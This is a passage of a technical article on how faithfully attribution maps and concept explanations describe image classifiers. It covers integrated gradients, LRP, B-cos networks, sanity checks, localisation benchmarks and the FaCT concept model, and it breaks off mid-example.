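# Faithful Input Attribution and the Assumptions Behind Concept Explanations of Neural Networks

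## What do attribution maps and concept explanations tell us?

Attribution maps and concept explanations are two ways to find out what a neural network based a particular output on. Researchers developed both mainly on image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a label such as "school bus". An attribution map scores each pixel or patch of the picture by how much it contributed to the label, and people usually view it as a heatmap laid over the picture. A concept explanation instead scores patterns inside the network, such as "yellow" or "wheel". These methods are needed because nobody writes down the rule that a classifier follows. Training fixes the rule in millions of numerical weights, which a person can't interpret by reading them.

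### From a picture to a score

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Successive layers turn this grid into coarser grids with a longer vector of numbers at each position. A layer's output, arranged as such a grid, is called a feature map. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical case, a classifier of bird species that turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a feature map of 7 by 7 positions, with 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each. Each position corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, but a wider area, called its receptive field, can influence it because most layers mix neighbouring positions. Vision transformers, the other common kind of image network, cut the picture into patches and carry one vector (a "token") per patch, and most of the same vocabulary applies to them.

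The last layers reduce the feature map to one raw score per class, called the logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Explanations often explain the logit rather than the probability, because a class's probability also changes whenever another class's logit does.

A channel is the set of numbers at one index, say the twentieth, across every position of the feature map. Some channels act as detectors for one thing, such as wheels or the color yellow, but many do not. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) examined ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and found that its channel 1660 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The channels in the previous layer that drove this response were rather different for the two classes, with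 a similarity of 0.47 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of channels. Newer models also have mixed responses. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, whose strongest responses are to a mix of dogs, violins and oceans.

The usual remedy is to read directions instead of single channels. The channel values at one position form a point in the activation space, which has one axis per channel, and a direction in that space is a weighted mix of channels. Suppose a layer had only two channels, and training had put "yellow" along (0.8, 0.6) and "wheel" along (0.6, −0.8). The first channel would rise by 0.8 for "yellow" and by 0.6 for "wheel", so reading it alone would mix the two concepts. Reading along the two directions separates them, because the directions are perpendicular (0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8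 = 0).

A third concept would have no perpendicular direction left, so it would have to overlap with the first two. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed, with small networks and artificial data, that training packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, provided the features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this works because the features are rarely active together, so they seldom interfere, and the network can tolerate some interference. A channel can therefore mix concepts either because the axes do not line up with the concepts or because of crowding, where the layer has more features than dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents crowding in large trained networks as a hypothesis, while noting that many directions found so far carry a clearer single meaning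 than neurons do.

### Where, and what

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "school bus", and the attribution map highlights the side of the vehicle. That region includes the bus's colour, row of windows, lettering and wheels. The map gives each pixel a single score for all of these features together, so it cannot show whether the classifier would have given a blue bus the same label.

A concept explanation divides the same evidence among concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of a school bus. The model's explanation includes a "wheel" concept from a late layer and a "yellow" concept from an early one, and yellow accounts for 4.3% of the school-bus logit. Few people looking at a heatmap that highlights a yellow bus would guess that the color contributes so little.

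Sometimes the location marked by a heatmap is enough to reveal a problem. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) recounts the case of a horse classifier that relied on a copyright watermark in the corner of the photographs, which the heatmap marked. Location is not enough when several possible reasons lie in the same region. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows three faces that a network sorted into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. All three heatmaps mark the region of the eyes. The paper's analysis attributes the classifications to large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles for the oldest face. Similarly, the paper's heatmap for a northern flicker marks the head, with its black eye and red stripe,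 but doesn't show whether colour or form was decisive.

People fill such gaps themselves, but unreliably. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier experiment in which different participants confidently took the same pixel-based explanations as support for contradictory conclusions.

### Three steps, and what can go wrong at each

A full concept explanation has to find the concepts, measure how much each one affects the output, and show where each appears in the image. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) defines its task this way, and *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) divides its results into what, how much and where. Many methods don't do all three. *CE-FAM* (2025) lists several that locate concepts without determining what each contributes to the prediction.

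Finding concepts means choosing directions. One way is to start from examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, take photographs of, say, striped things and a set of random photographs, train a simple linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and use the vector perpendicular to the dividing boundary as the direction for "striped". The other way is to let an algorithm propose directions. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main algorithms of this kind solve versions of one problem. Stack the activations of many pictures into a matrix A, one row per picture, and look for two smaller matrices such that

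A ≈ UVᵀ.

The columns of V are the concept directions, and each row of U records how strongly each concept is present in one picture. The algorithms differ in the constraints they place on U and V. K-means clustering assigns one concept to each row. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires perpendicular directions. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) excludes negative numbers, so concepts can add up but not cancel. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for the purpose, allows only a few active concepts at a time.

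UVᵀ only approximates the activations A. On ResNet-50, the error relative to the activations was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means, where 0 would be perfect. When an analyst runs such an algorithm on a trained network, the network still computes with A, so whatever UVᵀ missed still influences the label but is missing from the explanation.

The second step, measuring the effect, has at least three versions, which measure different things. Kim and colleagues measure how the logit of a class responds to a small change in the layer's activations along the concept's direction. If h maps the layer's activations to the logit and v is the concept's direction, the sensitivity for one picture is the slope ∇h · v. Their score for a class is the fraction of its pictures with a positive slope. Since only the sign counts, a concept with a tiny positive slope in every picture gets the full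 score of 1.

Another version removes the concept and measures how the output changes. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for the smallest set of concepts whose erasure from the internal representation changes the model's behaviour. Elisha and colleagues instead blank out the regions where a concept appears and record the relative fall in probability. This is simple, but it also removes everything else in those regions. Blanking the yellow of a school bus, for example, removes most of the bus. The third version measures each concept's share of a total. The 4.3% for "yellow" is such a share, and it comes from a model designed so that the contributions of all concepts add up exactly to the logit.

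To show where a concept appears, many methods take its strength at each position of the feature map and stretch that small grid to the size of the picture, as Chen and colleagues do with their 7-by-7 maps. The result looks smooth and detailed, but it comes from only 49 numbers, and the approach assumes that the evidence for each position lies in the pixels directly beneath it. Other methods show the picture crops that score highest for the concept. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) traces the concept back to the pixels with ordinary attribution methods, so its heatmaps inherit whatever faults those methods have.

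### Four assumptions about what a concept may be

Approximations can enter at all three steps, but prior assumptions enter mostly at the first, when someone chooses which images, parts of images or words the search will start from. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object to four of these assumptions, though each was made for a good reason.

- A concept has a fixed size. With CRAFT, Fel and colleagues cut the pictures into crops and search for patterns among the crops. This steers the search towards something local and away from whole scenes. Modern networks also train on crops, so a crop is a familiar input, whereas a segment cut out and set on a plain background can introduce artefacts of its own.

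- A concept is a part of an object. Chen and colleagues built a network that compares patches of a new picture with learned example patches, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow for instance. They chose parts because ornithologists and radiologists explain hard cases in this way, by pointing at a detail and naming what it resembles. Their training also needs no labels for the parts, only for the species.

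- A concept belongs to one class. Chen and colleagues allot ten example patches to each species, and CRAFT collects the pictures that the model assigns to one class, mistakes included, and factorises those. People tend to ask about one class at a time ("why does it call this a shovel?"), and the job stays small: Ghorbani and colleagues found 50 pictures per class sufficient.

- The list of concepts is fixed in advance. The user may supply it, as with Kim and colleagues, or the designer may build it into the network, as in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes the class from them. Every concept then arrives with a name. A doctor or a regulator with no training in machine learning can test a hunch, sometimes with as few as 30 pictures from a search engine.

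These assumptions often occur together. The sparrow's head is a small patch, a part and a property of one species. Recent work still relies on such assumptions. ConEx, published in 2026, uses a language-based procedure to list attributes separately for each class. A wrong assumption is hard to correct later because a concept that the search left out receives no importance score or heatmap, and the finished explanation doesn't show that it is missing.

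### Faithful, understandable, correct

An explanation can be faithful, understandable or correct, and these properties are easy to confuse, though none guarantees another. It is faithful if it describes what the model's computation actually uses, and understandable if a person can grasp it. It is correct if the reason it gives is true of the world. For example, yellow paint really is a mark of American school buses.

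Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" in a well-known classifier was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They inspected 50 training pictures and saw a jersey in 48. This explanation is easy to understand, and there is some evidence that explanations of this kind are faithful. When they removed the five top-ranked concepts from pictures that the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80% of them. The fault is in the model's reason for its classification, because a jersey is not a basketball. An explanation that ranked the ball first would have seemed more sensible but would have been less faithful to the model.

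*Visual-TCAV* (2024) has a similar case, in which a network labelled an ox "dalmatian" and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. The explanation is useful precisely because the label is wrong. CRAFT has a stranger case, in which a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, and the two leading concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants". The researchers chose the name "ski pants" after looking at the training pictures that activate the concept most, which show people in winter clothing clearing snow, so the name fits those pictures but not this one.

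An explanation can also be faithful without helping the reader understand the network. Even if we computed channel 1660's exact contribution to a logit, the reader would learn only that something shared by clocks and cauliflowers had affected it.

The literature does not always distinguish the three. Ghorbani and colleagues define a concept as important if its presence is necessary for the true prediction of a class, and they add that the object itself is necessary while the background colour is not. This is true of objects, but an explanation should find out whether it is true of a given network, and their jersey example suggests that it often is not. Elisha and colleagues hope that coherent, human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations, but their procedure screens candidates partly by how well the concepts cover the object in the picture. A copyright watermark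 would be unlikely to pass that screening, or even to make the initial list of attributes for "horse". The heatmaps would then show manes and hooves even though the classifier still relied on the watermark.

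## When does a pixel attribution follow the model's computation?

A classifier turns pixels into a logit by a known series of multiplications and additions, so it should be possible to trace the logit back through that series and credit each pixel with its part. Several attribution methods do this, and their scores add up exactly to the value they explain. This property, called completeness, does not guarantee that the attribution map reflects the computation, because the same total can be split among the pixels in many ways.

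### Three formulas and the choices they leave open

Write F(x) for the logit that a network computes from an input x, and xᵢ for one of the numbers in that input. The simplest attribution is gradient times input:

Aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input is the slope of the logit with respect to one input value, multiplied by that value. For a linear model, F(x) = w·x, it gives wᵢxᵢ, which is the amount that input adds to the output. Many image classifiers are close to this case. They use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so around any one picture the network computes F(x) = w(x)·x + b(x). The term b(x) collects the effect of the biases, the constants that ordinary layers add to their weighted sums. Gradient times input leaves out b(x), which can be large. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and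 Vision Transformers*, trained small classifiers with different normalisation layers and found that in some of them the bias terms made up most of the gap between the two top-scoring classes.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids the problem by explaining a difference. The user picks a baseline input x′, often a black image, and the method averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the picture:

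Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), whether or not the model has biases. The user still has to choose the baseline x′. The factor in front is zero wherever the picture equals the baseline, so with a black baseline the black stripes of a zebra get a score of zero, even if the classifier relies on them.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, works backwards from the logit. Each unit j has a relevance Rⱼ and hands it down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they sent:

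Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to unit j. The rule for sharing relevance remains open. Suppose a unit received contributions of +4 and −2 and has a relevance of 2. The formula assigns 4 and −2 to the two inputs, while a common variant that counts only positive contributions assigns 2 and 0. Both preserve the total of 2.

Transformers add a harder choice about how to divide relevance, because their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the picture. The attention weights set how much each patch draws on every other patch, and the values are what it draws. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule in AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. The rule gives half of the relevance to each factor, then passes the attention weights' half back to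 the patches that determined them. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but the network's arithmetic doesn't require it.

### The B-cos layer

The alternative is to change the network so that one decomposition becomes the natural one. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, did this by replacing the weighted sum inside every unit. An ordinary unit computes w·x, which equals ‖w‖‖x‖cos(x,w), the length of the weight vector times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weight vector at one, written ŵ, and raises the size of the cosine to a power B while keeping its sign:

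f(x) = ‖x‖ · |cos(ŵ,x)|^B · sgn(cos(ŵ,x))

Since ŵ·x already contains one factor of ‖x‖ and one cosine, the same unit can also take the form

f(x) = (ŵ·x) · |cos(ŵ,x)|^(B−1)

With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit with a normalised weight vector. With B = 2, a unit whose weights lie at 60 degrees to the input outputs a quarter of the input's length, compared with half when B = 1. The output never exceeds ‖x‖, and equals it only when the weights and input point the same way. The unit has no bias, and it needs no ReLU because the cosine factor already makes it non-linear.

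Now compute the factor |cos(ŵ,x)|^(B−1) for one particular input and hold it fixed. What remains is a linear unit with the weights |cos(ŵ,x)|^(B−1) ŵ. The rows of all the units in a layer form a matrix W̃(a), which depends on the layer's input a. A network of L layers therefore computes

F(x) = W̃_L(a_L) ⋯ W̃₂(a₂) W̃₁(x) x = W(x) x

because a product of matrices is itself a matrix. The logit of class c is the sum over i of W(x)_cᵢ xᵢ, and each term in that sum is the contribution of one input number. This is what makes the network dynamic-linear.

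A two-layer example with B = 2 and input (3, 4) shows the collapse. The first layer has weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosines with the input are 0.6 and 0.8, so it outputs 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The second layer has one weight vector, (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine with (1.8, 3.2) is 0.991, so it outputs 3.61. Multiplying the two layers' cosine-scaled weight matrices gives the row (0.357, 0.635). Multiplying its entries by the original inputs, 3 and 4, gives contributions of 1.07 and 2.54, which sum to the second layer's output of 3.61.

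Böhle and colleagues treat the other parts of a modern network the same way. In an attention layer, they hold the attention weights fixed and treat the layer as linear in its tokens, so all the credit goes through the values and none goes to whatever determined the weights. AttnLRP instead splits the credit evenly between the weights and the values. Böhle and colleagues also hold fixed the standard deviation that normalisation layers divide by, and in their convolutional networks they remove the constants that such layers would add. Vision transformers, however, add a learned vector for each patch's position. Part of the logit comes from those vectors, so the pixel contributions alone do not sum to the logit. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a transformer without such vectors to future work.

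The input encoding also had to change. A black pixel is usually encoded as (0, 0, 0), so its contribution, weight times input, is always zero. The network therefore receives six numbers per pixel, the red, green and blue values and one minus each of them, so that no colour is encoded as all zeros. A dynamic-linear attribution doesn't require choosing a baseline, but the encoding partly serves the same purpose.

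### Two inputs, several complete answers

A single unit shows what completeness does not determine. Let B = 2, ŵ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4). The input vector has length 5 and its cosine with ŵ is 3/5 = 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The dynamic-linear weights are (0.6, 0), which gives contributions of (1.8, 0). The second input gets no credit because its weight is zero.

Yet the second input does affect the output, because it lengthens x and turns it away from ŵ. For a positive first input, the unit computes

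f(x) = x₁² / √(x₁² + x₂²)

This function's slopes at (3, 4) are 0.984 and −0.288, so gradient times input gives (2.952, −1.152), which also sums to 1.8.

We can test both attributions by setting one input to zero at a time. With the second input at zero, x and ŵ point the same way and the output rises from 1.8 to 3, so the second input had lowered the output by 1.2. Gradient times input comes close to this with −1.152, but the dynamic-linear attribution misses it entirely. With only the first input at zero, the output falls by 1.8 to zero. The dynamic-linear attribution is exactly right for this input, while gradient times input gives 2.952, which is far too high.

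| | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic-linear | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Gradient times input | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 4) | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Fall in output when the input alone is set to zero | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The last row shows why a different formula would not help. The effects of removing each input separately sum to 0.6, so any attribution that sums to 1.8 must get at least one of those effects wrong. The two inputs interact, and a method that satisfies completeness must divide the interaction between them somehow. Integrated gradients can give either of the other two answers, depending on the baseline.

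This also holds for a stack of units. If we double the input of a bias-free B-cos stack, every cosine stays the same and the output doubles. For any function that scales this way, gradient times input sums to the output (Euler's theorem). Such a network therefore always has at least two complete attributions, which usually differ.

The same caution applies to the 4.3% share of "yellow" in the school-bus logit, because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built FaCT from B-cos networks. Painting the bus blue would not necessarily lower the logit by 4.3%.

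### What a complete attribution cannot tell you

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues formalized this worry in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear. A method is linear if the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values from game theory, have both properties. The theorem shows that, for any reasonably rich class of models, someone who uses such scores to infer how a model would respond to a change in one feature can end up doing no better than random guessing.

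A complete attribution method can give an input the same score for two functions that respond in opposite directions to a small change in that input. For example, F(x) = x and G(x) = 3x − 2x² are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method with a baseline of zero must give the input a score of 1 at x = 1 for both. But the slope at x = 1 is 1 for F and −1 for G, so a small increase in x raises F but lowers G.

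The theorem is a worst-case result over a whole class of models, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients performs at chance on any particular classifier. It also concerns methods that work from the input-output function and a baseline. The B-cos decomposition also depends on how the layers factor that function, so the proof doesn't obviously carry over to it, although the two-input example leads to much the same warning. Either way, the practical advice from Bilodeau and colleagues seems sound. They recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model and then, where possible, testing it by running the model on changed inputs.

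### Does training for alignment help?

Böhle and colleagues point out that an ordinary ReLU network already has an exact linear summary for every input, but people can't make sense of it and it does badly on quantitative tests. So they don't defend B-cos networks on exactness alone. To the objection that a decomposition can be complete and uninformative, they reply that B-cos training makes this one informative. In their 2022 paper, they write that they optimise their networks "to be explainable under this particular form of backpropagation".

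Each unit's output has an upper limit, which it reaches only when the unit's weights align with its input, so the network reaches its limit only when all of its units are aligned. The training loss, binary cross-entropy, scores each class separately and falls as the correct class's logit grows, so training turns the weights towards patterns typical of that class. A larger B suppresses badly aligned units more, which strengthens the pressure towards alignment. By this argument, the row of W(x) for a class should come to resemble the object itself, and in the published pictures it often does.

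For a single unit, we can calculate how far alignment answers the objection. The dynamic-linear weights and the true gradient differ by a vector of length (B−1)·|cos|^(B−1)·|sin|, where both functions take the angle between the weights and the input. This gap is zero when the two are parallel. For B above 1 it is also zero when they are perpendicular, but then the unit's output is zero too. With B = 2, the gap is largest at 45 degrees, where it is 0.5. The two-input example is close to this worst case, with a gap of 0.48, and a well-aligned unit would have a much smaller one. How closely the units of a trained deep network align with their inputs has to be measured, and an increase in alignment may not be enough to make the gap small.

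The main evidence is a localisation test called the grid pointing game. Böhle and colleagues put nine pictures of different classes into a 3-by-3 grid, compute the attribution for each class in turn, and measure how much of the positive attribution falls in that class's cell. An even spread would score 11%. On a B-cos ResNet-50, the dynamic-linear attribution scored 90.2%. Integrated gradients scored about 57% on the same network and about 27% on a conventional ResNet-50. The comparison on the same network matters most because both methods satisfy completeness (integrated gradients relative to its baseline), yet their maps differ greatly.

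The test does not prove faithfulness, because it assumes that the network recognises each small picture from that picture alone. As Böhle and colleagues note, a method therefore loses points for reporting a real influence from a neighbouring cell. Attention in vision transformers spans the whole grid, so for these models they used 2-by-2 grids and applied the network in a sliding window to keep the assumption roughly true. A B-cos ViT-B scored 74.6% on this version, compared with 25% for attribution spread evenly over the grid. With four convolutional layers in front of the transformer, the score rose to 86.5%.

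A failure in Böhle and colleagues' own experiments may be more persuasive than the scores. Some of the networks, which had no bias terms, learned to produce a substitute from the edges of the picture. The edges contributed strongly to every class, and features of the object then lowered the outputs for the wrong classes. The attribution maps showed this correctly, but the bright edges on every picture made them hard to read. Böhle and colleagues changed the training targets to reduce the incentive for evidence against the wrong classes, and the maps then concentrated on the objects. The decomposition can therefore expose unexpected behaviour. The readability of the maps depends on the training objective, whereas completeness held before and after the change.

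### Randomised weights and deleted pixels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a map depends on what the network learned, rather than whether its scores add up. It replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output and working down, and compares the maps before and after. A map that reflects what the network learned should change when those weights are replaced. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation maps, which people liked for their crisp outlines, barely changed when the upper layers became random. Those outlines came largely from the picture, much as an edge detector would produce them.

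Passing this test is only weak evidence that an attribution follows the model's computation. A method that generated noise from the network's weights would pass, since new weights would give new noise. Failing the test is informative, but can mislead when the formula multiplies by the input. The outline of a bright object then remains in the product whatever the weights are, so a visual similarity measure may show little change even when the weight part of the attribution is completely different. This applies to both gradient times input and B-cos contribution maps, so it helps to inspect W(x) separately.

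Deletion and insertion test an attribution map by changing the picture. Deletion removes regions in order of claimed importance and records how fast the model's score falls. Insertion starts from an empty picture and adds regions in the same order. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea using the original picture x, a baseline picture x₀ and a set of regions S. The sufficiency of S is the model's score on an image that shows x inside S and x₀ everywhere else. Its necessity is one minus the score on an image that shows x₀ inside S and x everywhere else.

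Unlike a sum, these numbers come from running the model on changed inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Current methods search for the best ordering directly. A greedy search tries every region, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats with the rest. With 64 regions, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, that takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the model for one picture. The greedy search can still miss regions that matter only in combination. Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE, samples whole sets of a fixed size and concentrates on those that score well. In one example, starting the greedy search from such a set raised the area under the insertion curve from 0.772 to 0.889.

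Such a gain needs careful interpretation because the search maximises sufficiency, which is also what the insertion curve measures. The regions it finds do restore the score, but this doesn't establish that the network relied on them in the full picture. If a bus's windows and its lettering are each enough for the network to predict "school bus", the search can pick the windows and rank the lettering near the bottom. Masked pictures are unlike the training data, so a score may fall because of the grey patch itself. The result depends on x₀ too, so the method shares the baseline problem of integrated gradients.

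Gu and colleagues also use their masks to correct hallucinations, which avoids some of this problem. They tested cases in which two models that answer questions about images had given hallucinated answers. Applying a single TRACE mask corrected 94.44% of these cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.00% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The goal here is to correct the answer, so it matters less what the model used in the unaltered picture.

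### How the methods compare on current architectures

Researchers developed most attribution methods on convolutional networks, and a method's ranking there is a poor guide to its ranking on vision transformers. Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight pretrained networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. When the methods were ranked by how well they localise on each network, the average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention.

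One of the 13 methods needs a word of explanation because it is so common. Grad-CAM takes a late feature map, weights each channel by its average gradient, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Aᵏ is channel k, and αₖ is its average gradient. The method does not guarantee completeness, and it covers only the layers after the chosen feature map.

A popular version of the localisation test counts a hit if the map's highest point falls inside a box around the object. The objects are large and central, so a randomly placed point scores 0.61. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 and 1.00 on three transformer-based networks. Integrated gradients fell from 0.92 on ResNet-50 to 0.64 on the plain transformer ViT-B/16, barely above the random score. Because the random score is so high, Nishankar and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, the share of the attribution that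 lies within the object's exact outline, on which a random map scores 0.18.

| Share of attribution on the object | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image. Swin-B is a transformer that limits attention to local windows. No method scored above 0.60 on any network. Grad-CAM's perfect scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.60, and its failure on EfficientViT-B2 became clearer.

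The table does not rank maps by faithfulness. A faithful map for the horse classifier that relied on a watermark would put most of its attribution off the horse, and this measure would lower the map's score for that. Nishankar and colleagues also took absolute values before scoring, so evidence against a class counts the same as evidence for it.

Nishankar and colleagues tried and failed to measure faithfulness directly. They altered small random sets of input features and correlated the attributed importance of each set with the change in the output. Every average correlation lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while the scores of individual pictures had a standard deviation of about 0.23. A statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Each set had 224 features, well under 1% of the picture, which may be too few to change the output. They limit their conclusion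 to this standard configuration, but practitioners get it by default, so a published "faithfulness correlation" is weak evidence unless it has been shown to separate good maps from bad ones.

It is also not always clear what people are comparing. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and found that most do not fully explain how they adapted it. A transformer has no single equivalent of a convolutional feature map. Wall and colleagues list six places in each transformer block where the activations could be taken, and each gives a map with a different meaning. Some choices can give no map at all. Nishankar and colleagues had to take the activations from the start of the last block of their ViT-B/16, because its classifier reads only a summary token at the end and the final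 patch tokens therefore receive no gradient.

### Accuracy, and converting networks that already exist

None of the eight networks in that benchmark is a B-cos network, and neither are most networks in use. Whether to switch depends partly on how much accuracy is lost. After a standard 90 passes through the ImageNet training data, a B-cos ResNet-50 classified 75.9% of the validation images correctly, 0.2 percentage points below its conventional counterpart. The largest loss among the 11 convolutional networks that Böhle and colleagues trained this way was 2.0 points. When they trained conventional networks without bias terms, most did no better than the B-cos versions and some did much worse, which suggests that the loss comes more from removing biases than from the cosine factor.

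B-cos networks can lose more accuracy with other training recipes and architectures. With a longer, more elaborate recipe, the B-cos ResNet-50 reached 79.5%, but its gap to the conventional version grew to 1.4 points. The B-cos version of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional design, lost 5.0 points. Among vision transformers, the loss depends on size: 10.3 points for the smallest, 5.2 for the next, and less than one for the two largest. The longer recipe also lowered the ResNet-50's score in the grid pointing game from 90.2% to 86.2%. Completeness follows from the architecture, but good localisation evidently also depends on how the network is trained.

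The need to train from scratch is also a drawback, probably the decisive one for large models. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) instead convert a pretrained network. This is plausible because a B-cos unit with B = 1 differs from a standard unit only in the bias and the length of the weight vector. In tests on convolutional networks and vision transformers, the converted networks matched B-cos networks trained from scratch in interpretability and often beat them in accuracy, with a fraction of the training. Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and report that it stayed competitive at classifying pictures from datasets it had not trained on.

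Wang, Rao and colleagues applied the approach to text in *B-cos LM* (2025). They convert pretrained language models such as BERT while fine-tuning them for a task, and the contributions then come from input words instead of pixels. They report accuracy comparable to ordinary fine-tuning, and explanations that outperformed those of post-hoc methods on automatic faithfulness tests and with human judges. They also made a first attempt at models that generate text, but most of their evidence comes from classifiers of about BERT's size, which are far smaller than the language models behind current chat systems.

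## How can a concept be traced exactly to pixels and to the output?

A B-cos network has exact pixel contributions because, for any given image, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. We can therefore split the network at any layer, with one matrix turning pixels into features and another turning those features into logits. FaCT, a classifier built by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, places a set of concepts at that point and makes everything above it depend only on them. Each logit then divides exactly into concept contributions, and each concept's activation divides exactly into pixel contributions.

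### Placing the concepts inside the network

The starting point is an already trained B-cos classifier, whose weights stay fixed throughout. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and a small vision transformer with a few convolutional layers in front. They pick a layer and train a sparse autoencoder on its features. Write fₚ for the feature vector at position p of the feature map. The encoder turns this vector into one number per concept:

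uₚ = TopK(ReLU(E fₚ))

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

f̂ₚ = Σₖ uₚₖ vₖ

Here uₚₖ is the activation of concept k at position p, and vₖ is the concept's direction in activation space. E is a matrix with one row per concept. TopK keeps the few largest values and sets the others to zero. If E fₚ were (3.1, 0.4, −0.8, 1.7) and TopK kept two values, the concept activations would be (3.1, 0, 0, 1.7). Training adjusts E and the directions to bring f̂ₚ as close as possible to fₚ.

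The autoencoders in FaCT have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and in most of the final versions only 16 or 32 of them can be active at any one position. For the last block of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 channels, that makes eight times as many concept directions as dimensions. The autoencoder treats every position separately and with the same weights, so a concept can be active at one position or at all of them, and nothing ties it to a class. (Sparse autoencoders have assumptions of their own, and different training runs find partly different concepts.)

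In FaCT, the next layer receives f̂ₚ instead of fₚ. If the autoencoder drops a faint pattern, no later layer receives it, so anything the concepts don't capture cannot influence the output.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder also adds constants in the encoder, before the ReLU, and in the decoder. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues remove them because the encoder's constant would add to a concept's activation without coming from any pixel, and the decoder's would add to the logit without belonging to any concept.

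The training features come from ImageNet's training pictures. Storing every feature would take too much space, especially for early layers with many positions, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues sample positions from each picture and favour those that contribute more to the predicted logit. This keeps each layer's dataset below 170 GB and concentrates the dictionary on features the classifier relies on. As a result, the dictionary is probably worse at reconstructing features that matter little to the prediction, such as those of a plain background.

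### From concepts to a logit

Take one picture and one class. The layers above the autoencoder then amount to a fixed set of weights, with a vector rₚ for each position, and the logit is

logit = Σₚ rₚ · f̂ₚ

Replacing f̂ₚ with the decoder's formula gives

logit = Σₖ Σₚ wₚₖ uₚₖ, where wₚₖ = rₚ · vₖ

The inner sum is the contribution of concept k. It adds up the concept's activation at each position multiplied by a weight for that position. There is no remainder because the later layers receive only the concepts.

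A feature map with two positions and two concepts is enough to show why the weights matter:

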